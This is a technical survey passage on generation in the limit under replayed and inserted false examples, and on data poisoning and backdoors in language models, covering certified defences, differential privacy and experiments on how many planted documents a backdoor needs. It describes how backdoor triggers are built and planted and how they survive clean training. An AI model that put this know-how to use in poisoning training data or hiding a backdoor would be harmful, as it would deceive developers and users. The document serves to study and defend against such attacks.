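### Replay compared with arbitrary false examples

In the insertion model, the adversary can add any false strings, but only finitely many. With replay, it can add any number of false strings, but only ones the generator has already output, so a generator that never made a mistake would never receive a false example.

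A proof that a generator tolerates a finite number of false examples does not by itself show that it can handle replay of its own outputs. If the generator eventually succeeds, it makes finitely many mistakes, so only finitely many different false strings can return to it. But using that bound to prove success would be circular, because returned mistakes can cause new ones without end.

Racca and colleagues use a collection in one of their proofs that shows how this happens. It contains the set of positive integers and, for each positive integer n, a language Lₙ made up of the numbers from 1 to n, zero and all the negative integers. A majority vote can handle any finite number of arbitrary false examples here. If most of the distinct examples are positive, the generator outputs the smallest unseen positive integer. Otherwise, it outputs an unseen number that is zero or negative. If the target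 is L₅ and 250 examples are false, at most 255 distinct examples can be positive, so the vote is correct once the generator has seen 511 distinct examples.

When the adversary can replay the generator's outputs, the vote can fail forever. Suppose the target is L₅ and the adversary shows 1 to 5. The generator outputs 6, the adversary replays it, and the same happens with 7. The adversary then shows 0, replays the next two outputs, shows −1, replays two more, and so on. It eventually shows every string in L₅, but positive numbers keep their majority, so every output from step 5 onward is wrong.

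Replay and insertion damage different guarantees. In the table, a guarantee "survives" if every collection of the stated kind that has the guarantee with clean data still has it with replay or insertion. For insertion, a guarantee counts as surviving even if the deadline grows with the number of inserted examples.

| Guarantee | Finitely many arbitrary false examples | Unlimited replay |
|---|---|---|
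| Uniform generation | Survives for finite collections, can fail for countable ones | Survives for all collections |
| Non-uniform generation | Survives for countable collections, can fail for uncountable ones | Survives for finite collections, can fail for countable ones |
| Generation in the limit | Survives for countable collections, can fail for uncountable ones | Survives for countable collections, can fail for uncountable ones |
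| Proper generation in the limit | Can fail with two languages | Survives with two languages, can fail with three |

### Why uniform generation survives

With clean data, two distinct examples are enough for the arithmetic progressions. Suppose the first example is 5 and the generator outputs 6. The adversary can then show 6 as the next example, and the generator would treat 7, 8 and 9 as safe, even though the target may be 5, 15, 25 and so on.

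If the generator ignored every example that matches one of its outputs, the adversary could show 5 and then nothing except the generator's own outputs. The number of distinct examples would pass any deadline while the generator still had only one example it could use.

Racca and colleagues have the generator keep outputting 5 until it receives a second distinct example. Only 5 can be replayed during this time, so the new example, say 15, must be valid. The generator now has two valid examples and can safely output 25. All its later outputs are valid too, so replaying them does no harm. The repeated 5s don't count as successes, because they aren't new, but the uniform standard allows failures before the deadline.

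This works for every collection that allows uniform generation with clean data, and it needs no extra examples. It covers Raman and Raman's collection built from primes and Li and Zhang's grid of columns. In both collections, a single arbitrary false example rules out any common deadline. Under replay, however, the first example is always valid, and it is enough to identify an infinite set of safe outputs.

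### Why non-uniform generation can fail

If the deadline depends on the target, the generator cannot determine how long to keep repeating its first example. Racca and colleagues prove that no other strategy solves this problem for every countable collection. Their proof uses the positive integers and the languages Lₙ.

Suppose a generator has a deadline of 100 distinct examples when the target is the set of positive integers. The adversary shows the numbers from 1 to 100, then feeds each output back to the generator as the next example. The target may be the positive integers, so every output from step 100 onward must be a new positive integer.

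However, the same stream is also allowed if the target is L₁₀₀. The stream's first 100 examples are valid, and all the others are replays. Because the outputs are always new, the number of distinct examples keeps growing and eventually passes the generator's deadline for L₁₀₀, however large that is. From then on, every output must be an unseen string that belongs to both languages. They share only the numbers from 1 to 100, which the adversary has already shown, so the generator misses one of its deadlines.

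The majority vote avoids this problem with inserted examples because its deadline can grow with the number of false ones. With replay, the replayed strings count towards the deadline, but there can be any number of them. Finite collections are safe because they always allow uniform generation. Racca and colleagues leave open exactly which infinite collections allow non-uniform generation with replay.

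### Witness Protection

Generation in the limit is easy for the same collection, because the adversary must eventually show every string in the target. The generator outputs only positive integers until it receives zero or a negative integer. It has never output such a number, so the example can't be a replay, and the target must be one of the languages Lₙ. The generator can then output new negative integers forever.

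This strategy works because the generator never outputs the strings it is waiting to see. Racca and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Witness Protection, which generates in the limit from every countable collection despite unlimited replay. The algorithm builds on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator and, like that generator, needs only membership queries.

The algorithm keeps a "sure set" of examples that it had not output before they appeared. These must be valid, so it uses only them to rule out languages. As a result, even a correct output can make a later example unusable as evidence. Suppose L₁ is now the positive multiples of 2, L₂ is the positive multiples of 3, and the target is L₂. Only an odd multiple of 3 can rule out L₁. If the generator outputs 3, a later example of 3 may be a replay, so the generator cannot use it to rule out L₁. If the generator output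 3, 9, 15 and so on in turn, the adversary could show each number just after the generator had output it. The generator would then receive every string in the target without ever being able to rule out L₁.

Witness Protection therefore reserves certain strings as witnesses. At step t, it works as follows:

1. It takes the first t languages in the list and discards any that lack a string in the sure set.
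2. For each pair of remaining languages, it looks for strings that belong to the later one but not the earlier one and that it has not yet output. The first such string, in a fixed order, becomes a witness.
3. It finds the last critical language. A language now counts as critical if every earlier remaining language contains all of it, apart from strings that the generator has already output.
4. It outputs a string from the critical language that is not in the sure set, not an earlier output and not a witness.

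(Languages have infinitely many strings, so the algorithm actually makes these comparisons on a finite initial part of the list of strings, which it extends until it finds an output.)

In the example with multiples, suppose the adversary first shows 6. The generator considers only L₁ and outputs 2, which is false because the target is L₂. If the adversary then shows 2 back, an algorithm for clean data would permanently discard L₂, but Witness Protection ignores the 2. It reserves 3 as the witness that can rule out L₁. It may continue to output false strings such as 4, but the adversary must eventually show 3. The 3 then joins the sure set and eliminates L₁, and the generator moves to L₂.

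To see why this works in general, suppose the target is at position 50. Every string in the sure set is valid, so the algorithm never discards the target. Some of the 49 earlier languages may lack a target string that the algorithm hasn't output by step 50. For each of these languages, the algorithm protects the first such string and discards the language once the adversary shows that string. The other earlier languages contain the whole target except for strings the algorithm has already output. The target therefore becomes critical after a finite time. Any critical language later in the list then lies inside the target, apart from earlier outputs. The algorithm never repeats those, so its new outputs are valid.

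Every language is infinite, so the witnesses can't use up all the possible outputs. At step 1,000, for example, there are at most 499,500 pairs of languages and therefore at most that many witnesses. But the adversary can delay showing a witness for arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough for the algorithm.

### One replayed string

For an uncountable collection, replay can make generation in the limit impossible. Racca and colleagues showed this by building a collection in which the generator can't avoid producing a misleading string. They couldn't use the collection of upward and downward languages in which one inserted 0 makes every generator fail, because under replay a generator can avoid outputting 0.

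Their collection uses integers and an endless series of extra strings called markers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One language consists of all the markers and nothing else. Every other language contains only the first b markers, for some number b, together with infinitely many integers. The number b is also the signal that separates two types of language:

- An upward language contains b and every integer from some point up.
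- A downward language lacks b and contains every integer below it.

Either type may contain any selection of other integers.

With clean data, the generator can output new markers until an integer appears. From then on, it takes the highest marker so far as its estimate of b, which is eventually correct. It outputs larger and larger integers if b has appeared and smaller and smaller ones if it hasn't.

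With replay, the adversary first shows the markers in order. The target may be the language of all markers, so the generator must eventually output one that it hasn't received. Suppose it outputs marker 25 after receiving the first 20. The adversary then shows markers 21 to 25 and no markers after that. Marker 25 may be a replay, so the generator can't determine whether the signal is 24 or 25.

The adversary now uses the same counting strategy as in the example with 0. It shows the integer 24 and counts upward from 26. Each time the generator outputs a new larger integer, the adversary skips it and shows the next number below 24.

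If the generator ever stops producing larger integers, it fails on an upward language with 24 markers, where marker 25 is the only false example. If it never stops, the adversary has listed a downward language with 25 markers, which contains none of the skipped numbers. The generator has then made infinitely many mistakes even though every example was valid, because it had to allow for a single replay.

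### Generators that name a language

A proper generator names a whole language at each step, and the replay adversary may then show any string from any language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues compare this to releasing successive versions of a model that anyone can use to produce text. They proved that proper generation can fail with just four languages. Li and Zhang (2026; not the pair who devised the grid of columns) reduced this to three in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked proofs about language generation. The proof checker Lean has verified this result.

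In one version of the three-language example, each language contains all the integers from 4 up and two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The adversary first shows 4. If the generator names the language with 1 and 2, the adversary then lists all the positive integers. The target may be the language with 1 and 3, in which case 2 is a replay, or the language with 2 and 3, in which case 1 is a replay. The generator has to name a language that lies inside both, but the collection has none. A generator that outputs single strings can safely choose any unseen number above 4.

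Li and Zhang also found the exact condition for proper generation from finite collections. Once the generator has named a first language, the adversary can replay all of it, so only strings outside that language can help identify the target. If some possible targets contain exactly the same strings outside it, the generator can't tell them apart, so the collection must include a language that lies inside all of them. The condition is that, for every first example, the generator can choose a first language that meets this requirement.

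When the condition holds, Li and Zhang's generator treats only strings outside its first answer as evidence. It chooses its later answers so that no false string outside the first answer can be replayed. It changes its answer at most N times for a collection of N languages.

With two languages, the condition always holds. If one lies inside the other, the generator can always name the smaller one. Otherwise it names one of them and switches if it receives a string outside that language. In the earlier example, where L₁ lacks only the number 1 and L₂ lacks only the number 2, the generator can name L₁ until 1 appears. That 1 can't be a replay, because it is not in L₁, so the target must be L₂.

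Racca and colleagues also prove that, even with clean data, membership queries alone are not enough for proper generation from every countable collection. Given any deterministic generator limited to such queries, they simulate the game to build a collection on which it fails. Whenever the generator names a language other than L₁, they add to that language a string that is not in L₁. If this happens infinitely often, L₁ is the target and the generator keeps making mistakes. If the generator eventually names only L₁, the target is another language, which lacks a string of L₁ that the adversary has withheld.

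### Replay when a learner classifies examples

In *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025) had already studied replay for learners that label examples instead of generating them. In each round, the learner announces a rule that labels every example 0 or 1. The adversary then shows an example with either its true label or a label that one of the learner's earlier rules gave it. The learner's mistakes count only when the adversary shows a true label.

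Suppose the items are the numbers from 1 to 1,024, and the true label is 1 from some unknown threshold up. With true labels, the learner can halve the range of possible thresholds after each mistake, so it makes at most about ten mistakes. With replay, this strategy can fail. The learner might first guess a threshold of 513, learn that 513 has label 0, and move its guess to 769. The two guesses give different labels to 600, and either label may be true. The adversary can now show 600 with either label forever, and the learner can't tell whether the label is a replay.

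Dmitriev and colleagues' learner starts by labelling everything 0. When it receives a label of 1 that contradicts its current rule, it lowers its threshold just enough to include that item. None of its earlier rules gave the item a 1, so the label must be true. Like Witness Protection, this learner avoids outputs that would make later evidence ambiguous. It may make as many as 1,024 mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of items. If the items arrive at random, their learner's expected number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

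### Data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering

Racca and colleagues liken their algorithms to methods that developers use against model collapse. Witness Protection ignores examples that may be replays, much as developers try to remove model-written text from training data. Some developers make such text easier to remove by watermarking their models' output, which means giving it a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect. Racca and colleagues also compare the restrictions on what their generators may produce to output filtering.

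The parallel with data cleaning depends on recognizing generated text perfectly. The generators in these proofs are deterministic, so they can reconstruct every earlier output from the examples. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a developer would need a complete record of it or a reliable detector. A complete record would identify only exact copies. Racca and colleagues acknowledge that people may paraphrase or edit generated text, mix it with their own writing or use other models.

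A single paraphrase can make the Witness Protection algorithm fail. Suppose a model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and someone publishes this as "Australia's capital is Sydney". The second sentence doesn't match any earlier output, so the algorithm adds it to the sure set. It then permanently discards every language that lacks the sentence, including the target. The paraphrase therefore acts as an arbitrary false example, as in the insertion model.

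For countable collections, the expansion trick can repair this if there are only finitely many such strings. The stream then lists an altered language, mixed with replays, and Witness Protection can handle such a stream. The generator must still recognise exact replays, and there is no bound on when it stops making mistakes. Racca and colleagues leave the general case, which combines replay with insertions and omissions, for future work.

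Output filtering is a weaker parallel. Developers usually filter out text they consider harmful or wrong, whereas Witness Protection also withholds valid strings because they would be useful as evidence later. A developer would find it hard to know which sentences to reserve, and other people could publish them anyway. Racca and colleagues note that such restrictions may conflict with the need for varied output, and leave open how replay affects variety.

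Text from other models is harder to fit into the replay game. A developer can record its own model's outputs and stop that model from producing certain strings, but it can't do either for a competitor's model. If other models keep producing new errors, the number of unrecognised false examples has no limit, so the expansion trick no longer works. Even without replay, a generator can then succeed on every countable collection only if the noise rate falls to zero.

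## How the insertion model compares with a poisoning attack

Raman and Raman's insertion model resembles a poisoning attack because someone adds false strings without revealing which ones they are. But the model's adversary has powers that few attackers have, and a different aim.

| | Adversary in the insertion model | Typical poisoning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows exactly how the generator works | Often knows little about the training procedure or the rest of the data |
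| Changes to the data | Adds false examples but must still show every valid string | Adds documents, and sometimes edits or replaces existing ones |
| Budget | Any finite number of false examples | A limited number of documents, usually a tiny fraction of the data |
| Order | Arranges all the examples, true and false | Usually has no control |
| Aim | Invalid outputs that never stop | Often one chosen behaviour under one trigger |
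| When the attack must work | Infinitely often, in an endless stream | After one finite training run |

The positive theorems are stronger because they hold against an adversary that knows the generator and controls the order of the examples. This adversary can work out every output of a deterministic generator in advance and arrange the examples accordingly. Someone who posts pages on the web can't do this without knowing what else a developer will collect.

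Developers usually shuffle their training data, which stops an attacker from arranging the true examples but also scatters the false ones. If 250 of a million examples are false and the order is random, the second half will contain about 125 false examples, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 10⁷⁵. Raman and Raman's second-half rule needs a second half with no false examples, so it would almost certainly fail here.

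An attacker who takes over a web page can replace a true document with a false one. The generator then receives a false example and loses a valid one. The insertion model doesn't allow that loss, but this matters little for validity, because Mehrotra and colleagues showed that a generator for a countable collection can tolerate even infinitely many omissions.

The insertion theorems measure contamination by the number of false examples. This measure fits an attack in which someone can plant 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset. Those documents are 0.025% of a million examples and 0.000025% of a billion. However, generation in the limit allows mistakes at any finite step, so an attacker who only needs the model to misbehave when training ends can succeed without contradicting the theorems.

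Theorems that bound how many examples a generator needs apply to finite datasets, but the datasets may have to be enormous. Raman and Raman's general bound for a finite collection of languages is at least the number of false examples times the number of languages. If 100 yes-or-no choices define a language, there are about 10³⁰ languages, and the bound for 250 false examples exceeds 10³² examples. Some collections need far fewer, but nobody has shown that a realistic collection does.

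The most important difference is the attacker's aim. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the usual backdoor attack. The attacker chooses a trigger, which may be a word, a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure. They add it to a set of prompts, pair each prompt with the response they want, and put the pairs into the training data. If the attack works, the model gives such responses when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

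A generator that succeeds in the insertion model may still respond badly to a trigger planted by poisoning, because success is judged on outputs the generator chooses itself. If the target language is the set of all acceptable conversations, the generator can succeed by producing acceptable conversations in which the trigger never appears. With a language model, the user chooses how the conversation begins, so an attacker with access to the model can include the trigger.

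### Prompts and triggers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's extension to prompts comes closer to this situation, because the adversary chooses how each output begins. If every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt, a generator can succeed in the limit even when no example begins with the prompt.

The full version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper also covers prompts with as few as one unseen valid continuation in the target language. For these prompts, the generator must also be able to query whether a candidate language lies entirely inside a given regular language. Both results assume clean data, so neither addresses poisoning.

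Mehrotra and colleagues' expansion trick extends the first result to any finite number of false examples. Adding or removing finitely many strings still leaves arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt, so the theorem applies to the expanded collection. The answers therefore eventually become valid, as they do without prompts. This means that finitely many poisoned examples can't keep a backdoor working forever in this game, even if they all contain the trigger.

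The theorem gives little protection in practice because it requires the adversary to show every valid string eventually, including all those that begin with the trigger. In a real dataset, the poisoned documents may be the only ones that contain the trigger, and training may end before any clean documents with the trigger appear.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the importance of such strings with an example. Two languages both contain every string that begins with the letter a. Of the strings that begin with b, L₁ contains those of odd length and L₂ contains those of even length. A generator that receives no prompts can avoid mistakes by outputting only strings that begin with a. But an adversary who can supply prompts can show the generator a billion of those strings and then give b as the prompt. The generator has no basis for choosing between an odd and an even length, so it may choose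 wrongly. When the adversary can supply prompts, no fixed number of examples is enough, even with two languages and clean data.

Suppose b is a trigger, the target is L₁, and up to 250 examples may be false. The attacker plants 250 strings of even length that begin with b. The generator can't rule out L₂ until it has received 251 strings of odd length that begin with b, and the billion strings beginning with a make no difference. In this example, the attack's strength depends on how many clean examples contain the trigger, not on how many there are in total.

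Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves theorems about backdoors, but for kernel regression instead of text generation. Kernel regression predicts a number by comparing an input with the training examples, and Granziol uses it as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker plants m nearly identical examples with a false label. If clean data has a negligible effect near the trigger and an example's similarity to itself is 1, the attack achieves a fraction m/(nλ + m) of its maximum effect, where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of a penalty against fitting them too closely.

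If nλ is 100, for example, 100 poisoned examples produce half of the maximum effect and 900 produce 90% of it. If the developer collects ten times as much data without changing λ, the attacker must plant ten times as many examples for the same effect. But if the developer also divides λ by ten, the number needed stays the same. Whether an attack requires a fixed number of examples or a fixed fraction of the data can therefore depend on how the developer adjusts training for larger datasets.

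Granziol also analyses a defence that penalises the model for being sensitive to small changes in its inputs. This weakens the backdoor but always makes the model fit its training data less closely.

### Limits on the corrupted fraction

Two older models deal with finite datasets and measure corruption as a fraction. In both, the clean examples come at random from a fixed source, so the adversary doesn't control their order.

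Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985 for learners that sort items into two classes. Each example has a fixed chance of being corrupt, and an adversary who knows everything about the learner can replace a corrupt example with anything. Michael Kearns and Ming Li later proved that, apart from trivial cases, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e unless the corrupted fraction is below e/(1 + e). For an error rate of 10%, this limit is about 9.1%.

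To see why, suppose a learner must separate spam from other email, and two possible rules disagree about only one kind of message, which makes up 10% of clean email. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are clean, and 100 of those are the disputed kind. The adversary supplies the other 100 examples, 9.1% of the total, which are messages of the same kind with the opposite label. The learner has 100 disputed messages with each label and can't tell which labels are false. Whichever label it chooses may be wrong, and it would then misclassify 10% of clean email.

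Collecting more data at the same corruption rate doesn't help, because both sets of labels grow together. To reach an error rate of 1%, the corrupted fraction must be below 0.99%, and to reach 0.1% it must be below about 0.1%. The error rate can't fall to zero at any constant rate of corruption. A similar limit applies to generators on some collections, where a constant noise rate means they never stop making errors.

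Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model concerns statistical estimates from data that comes mostly from an honest source, with the rest from an arbitrary source. Unlike Valiant's adversary, the arbitrary source can't adapt to earlier examples. It still causes an error that grows with the corrupted fraction and that no amount of data can remove.

Suppose the honest data follow a bell curve of known width and the task is to find its centre. If 10% of the data may be corrupt, the corruption can make two curves whose centres are 0.28 standard deviations apart produce exactly the same mixture. No method can then distinguish them, so none can guarantee an error below 0.14 standard deviations. The unavoidable error is about 0.013 standard deviations when 1% of the data is corrupt and 0.32 when 20% is. With enough data, the median's worst-case error approaches these limits, whereas a single extreme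 value can move the average as far as the attacker likes.

Neither model is much use for assessing backdoors, because a trigger may be extremely rare in ordinary use. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt per million, a backdoor that works every time adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. A generator can therefore meet a 1% error target and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

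### Certificates from voting

A certified defence proves that no attacker who poisons up to a given number of training examples could have changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced a widely used method for models that sort items into classes. The developer divides the training data into separate groups, trains a sub-model on each, and uses their most common answer. Each example's group must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one doesn't move others to different groups.

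Suppose 80 of 100 sub-models vote for one answer and 20 for another. Each poisoned example reaches only one sub-model, so at worst it switches one vote and reduces the 60-vote lead by two. After 29 switches the vote is 51 to 49, and one more produces a tie. The answer therefore withstands up to 29 poisoned examples, whatever they contain and however large the dataset is. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

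The number of sub-models limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote among 100 sub-models withstands only 49 poisoned examples. To withstand 250, which has been enough for some experimental attacks, a developer needs at least 501 sub-models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. The certificate proves only that a limited number of poisoned examples didn't determine the answer, which could still be wrong.

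*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends these certificates to generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. An attacker who changes an early token can therefore invalidate separate certificates for all the later ones. Sub-models are also unlikely to agree on a whole response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

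Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means an attacker within the budget can't change any token. Validity means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text. In one of their examples, where a user asks how to clean a surface, it matters whether the response recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, but not whether it begins with "You" or "To".

Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 50 of 100 sub-models vote for token A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Switching ten votes from A to B produces a tie, so ten poisoned examples may be enough to change the output. An attacker who wants token D, which has no votes, needs at least 27 switches. Taking 23 votes from A and four from B leaves 27 for A, 26 for B and 27 for D, and D may win the tie. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the fewest switches that could make a chosen token win.

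To certify a longer text, the sub-models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next. The guarantee for the whole text is the lowest guarantee at any position. The sub-models can instead each write a phrase of several tokens and vote on the phrases. This reduces the computation needed to certify validity, but can split the vote among slightly different phrases.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained a small language model to choose software tools and fill in the details. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 sub-models that all started from the same pretrained model. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the highest guarantee that 500 sub-models can give.

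The sub-models together chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without this training. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the loss in accuracy from using sub-models is unclear. Running the 500 sub-models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel would avoid the delay. Training only the last three layers of each sub-model made the system up to six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

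The guarantees were weaker when Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on human preferences between pairs of responses. They used 20 sub-models for each, so the guarantees could cover at most nine poisoned examples. On average, an attacker with one poisoned example couldn't change the first six or so tokens. With nine, that guarantee covered half a token or less. Validity was guaranteed for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and for eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples.

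Considering 100 prompts together raised this last figure to more than 21 tokens, because an attacker must spread the same budget over all of them. But an attacker with a backdoor may need only one of the 100 answers. Strong agreement can also be a bad sign, since Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases were often more robust because the sub-models had fallen back on standard refusals.

These certificates cover only the additional training. Poison in the original pretraining data would reach every sub-model, because they all start from the same model. Protecting that data in the same way would require pretraining hundreds of models on separate parts of it.

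The certificates cover triggers only in a limited sense. A certificate for a prompt that contains a trigger proves that a limited number of poisoned examples didn't determine the answer, but not that the answer would be the same without the trigger. Tests on ordinary prompts don't reveal how close the vote will be when the trigger is present. Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open problem, although they mention work by Pei and colleagues (2023) that certifies text classifiers against trigger words.

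They also tested a backdoor by altering 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Voting reduced the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificates can't explain this improvement, because there were far more poisoned examples than they cover. Shorter training may explain part of it, since each sub-model was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

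### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to training to limit the influence of each example, so that the results reveal little about any one of them. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Changing k examples can multiply it by at most exp(kε). If ε is 0.01 and an attacker changes 250 examples, this limit is about 12.

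This guarantee covers backdoors. An outcome can be any property of the trained model, including how it responds to a prompt with a particular trigger, and the guarantee holds even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. If clean training would produce a model with the attacker's chosen behaviour once in a million runs, an attacker who changes 250 examples can raise this to at most about 12 in a million.

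The protection weakens quickly as the attack grows or privacy is relaxed. With ε at 0.1, the factor for 250 examples is about 70 billion, which rules out almost nothing. Even a factor of 12 is useless if clean training would produce the behaviour more than about 8% of the time. The guarantee is therefore more useful against behaviour that would almost never arise by accident than against a slight bias that the model might have learned anyway.

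*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every countable collection and any ε above zero, a private generator can eventually produce only valid new strings, with probability 1. The privacy guarantee covers its whole sequence of outputs. It applies when an attacker replaces examples at particular steps rather than inserts new ones, because an insertion could shift every later example and so change the stream at all of those steps.

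The private generator adapts the priority algorithm, which ranks languages by how many of the examples lie outside them. One example changes each of these counts by at most one, so random noise can hide its effect. Each update to the ranking weakens the privacy guarantee, so the generator updates only at steps 1, 64, 729, 4,096 and so on, the sixth powers of whole numbers. The noise grows in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while a language's limit on false examples grows in proportion to the number itself. The noise therefore eventually becomes too small relative to that limit to affect the ranking.

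The private generator also inherits the priority algorithm's tolerance for omissions and for infinitely many false examples, as long as their rate tends to zero. This tolerance concerns the generator's eventual output, whereas the privacy guarantee limits an attacker's influence at every step. Limiting that influence doesn't ensure valid output early on, because the generator may still make mistakes while it is learning, even without an attack.

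A private generator can take extremely long to succeed. If ε is 0.01 and the target is tenth on the list, the typical noise doesn't fall to the level of the target's limit until the generator has seen about 11 trillion examples. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues construct finite collections for which one example is enough without privacy, but with 1,000 languages and ε at 0.01, a private generator needs about 69,000 examples for a two-thirds chance of success.

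For some infinite collections, privacy rules out a fixed deadline. *Private Uniform Language Generation* gives the exact condition for a fixed deadline under a slightly weaker form of privacy, which allows a small additional change in probabilities. Its generator looks for strings that would remain safe if it discarded any t of its examples. These are the same strings as in Raman and Raman's noisy closure at level t, so the calculation is the same whether the goal is to protect an example's privacy or to allow for the example being false. A private generator also has no fixed deadline for Raman and Raman's collection built from primes, where a single false example rules one out.

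## Experiments that poison a model's training data

Researchers measure how planted text affects a real model by adding a known amount of it to a training set, training a model on the result and testing the model's behaviour. They can add the text during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to turn it into a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

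### Budgets set as percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave a simulated attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker controlled 100 million tokens. Three of the four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, was meant to make the model favour a particular product, or get a particular fact wrong, whenever anyone asked about it.

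After fine-tuning the models into chatbots, Zhang and colleagues could still measure an effect from every attack except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The trigger made some models answer every prompt with gibberish, while their output looked normal without it. Models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

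The gibberish attack still worked when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attack depended on the percentage of planted text or the amount. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, so attackers would have to plant more text for larger models if the attack needs a fixed percentage, but not if it needs a fixed amount.

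### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training data. They gave larger models more clean data but the same number of planted documents. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

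Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much this raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is a very different share of each dataset:

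| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share planted with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If poisoning the largest model had required the same share of poisoned data as in the top row, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents. The 0.1% budget that Zhang and colleagues used would have been about 155,000 documents of this length.

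Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. At a fixed model size, this fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of planted documents.

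In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had processed. The model needed more planted examples when they were packed densely into the same batches, the groups of examples used for each update of the parameters. They suggest that the number of separate updates on planted data also matters.

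They also started the poisoning at three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. Four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,000 examples, were enough each time, although the model had processed four times as much clean data by the last point as by the first.

### Later clean training

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's training on clean data for at least 1,700 more updates, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples. They compared only three mixtures, so they couldn't say why the mixture mattered. Clean training also made one backdoor harder to notice, because phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which had sometimes set it off at first, stopped doing so long before the real trigger lost its effect.

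A more targeted kind of clean training worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on questions in German with answers in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. A developer could write examples like these without knowing the trigger, but would have to guess what behaviour the attacker had planted.

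### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of planted examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples:

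success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed therefore rises as the dataset grows, but extremely slowly. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula. Their fitted formula for pretraining didn't depend on the size of the dataset.

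The training settings affected the number of planted examples needed more than the size of the dataset did. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch to German at least 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At a fixed dataset size, reducing the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) to a sixteenth of its value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

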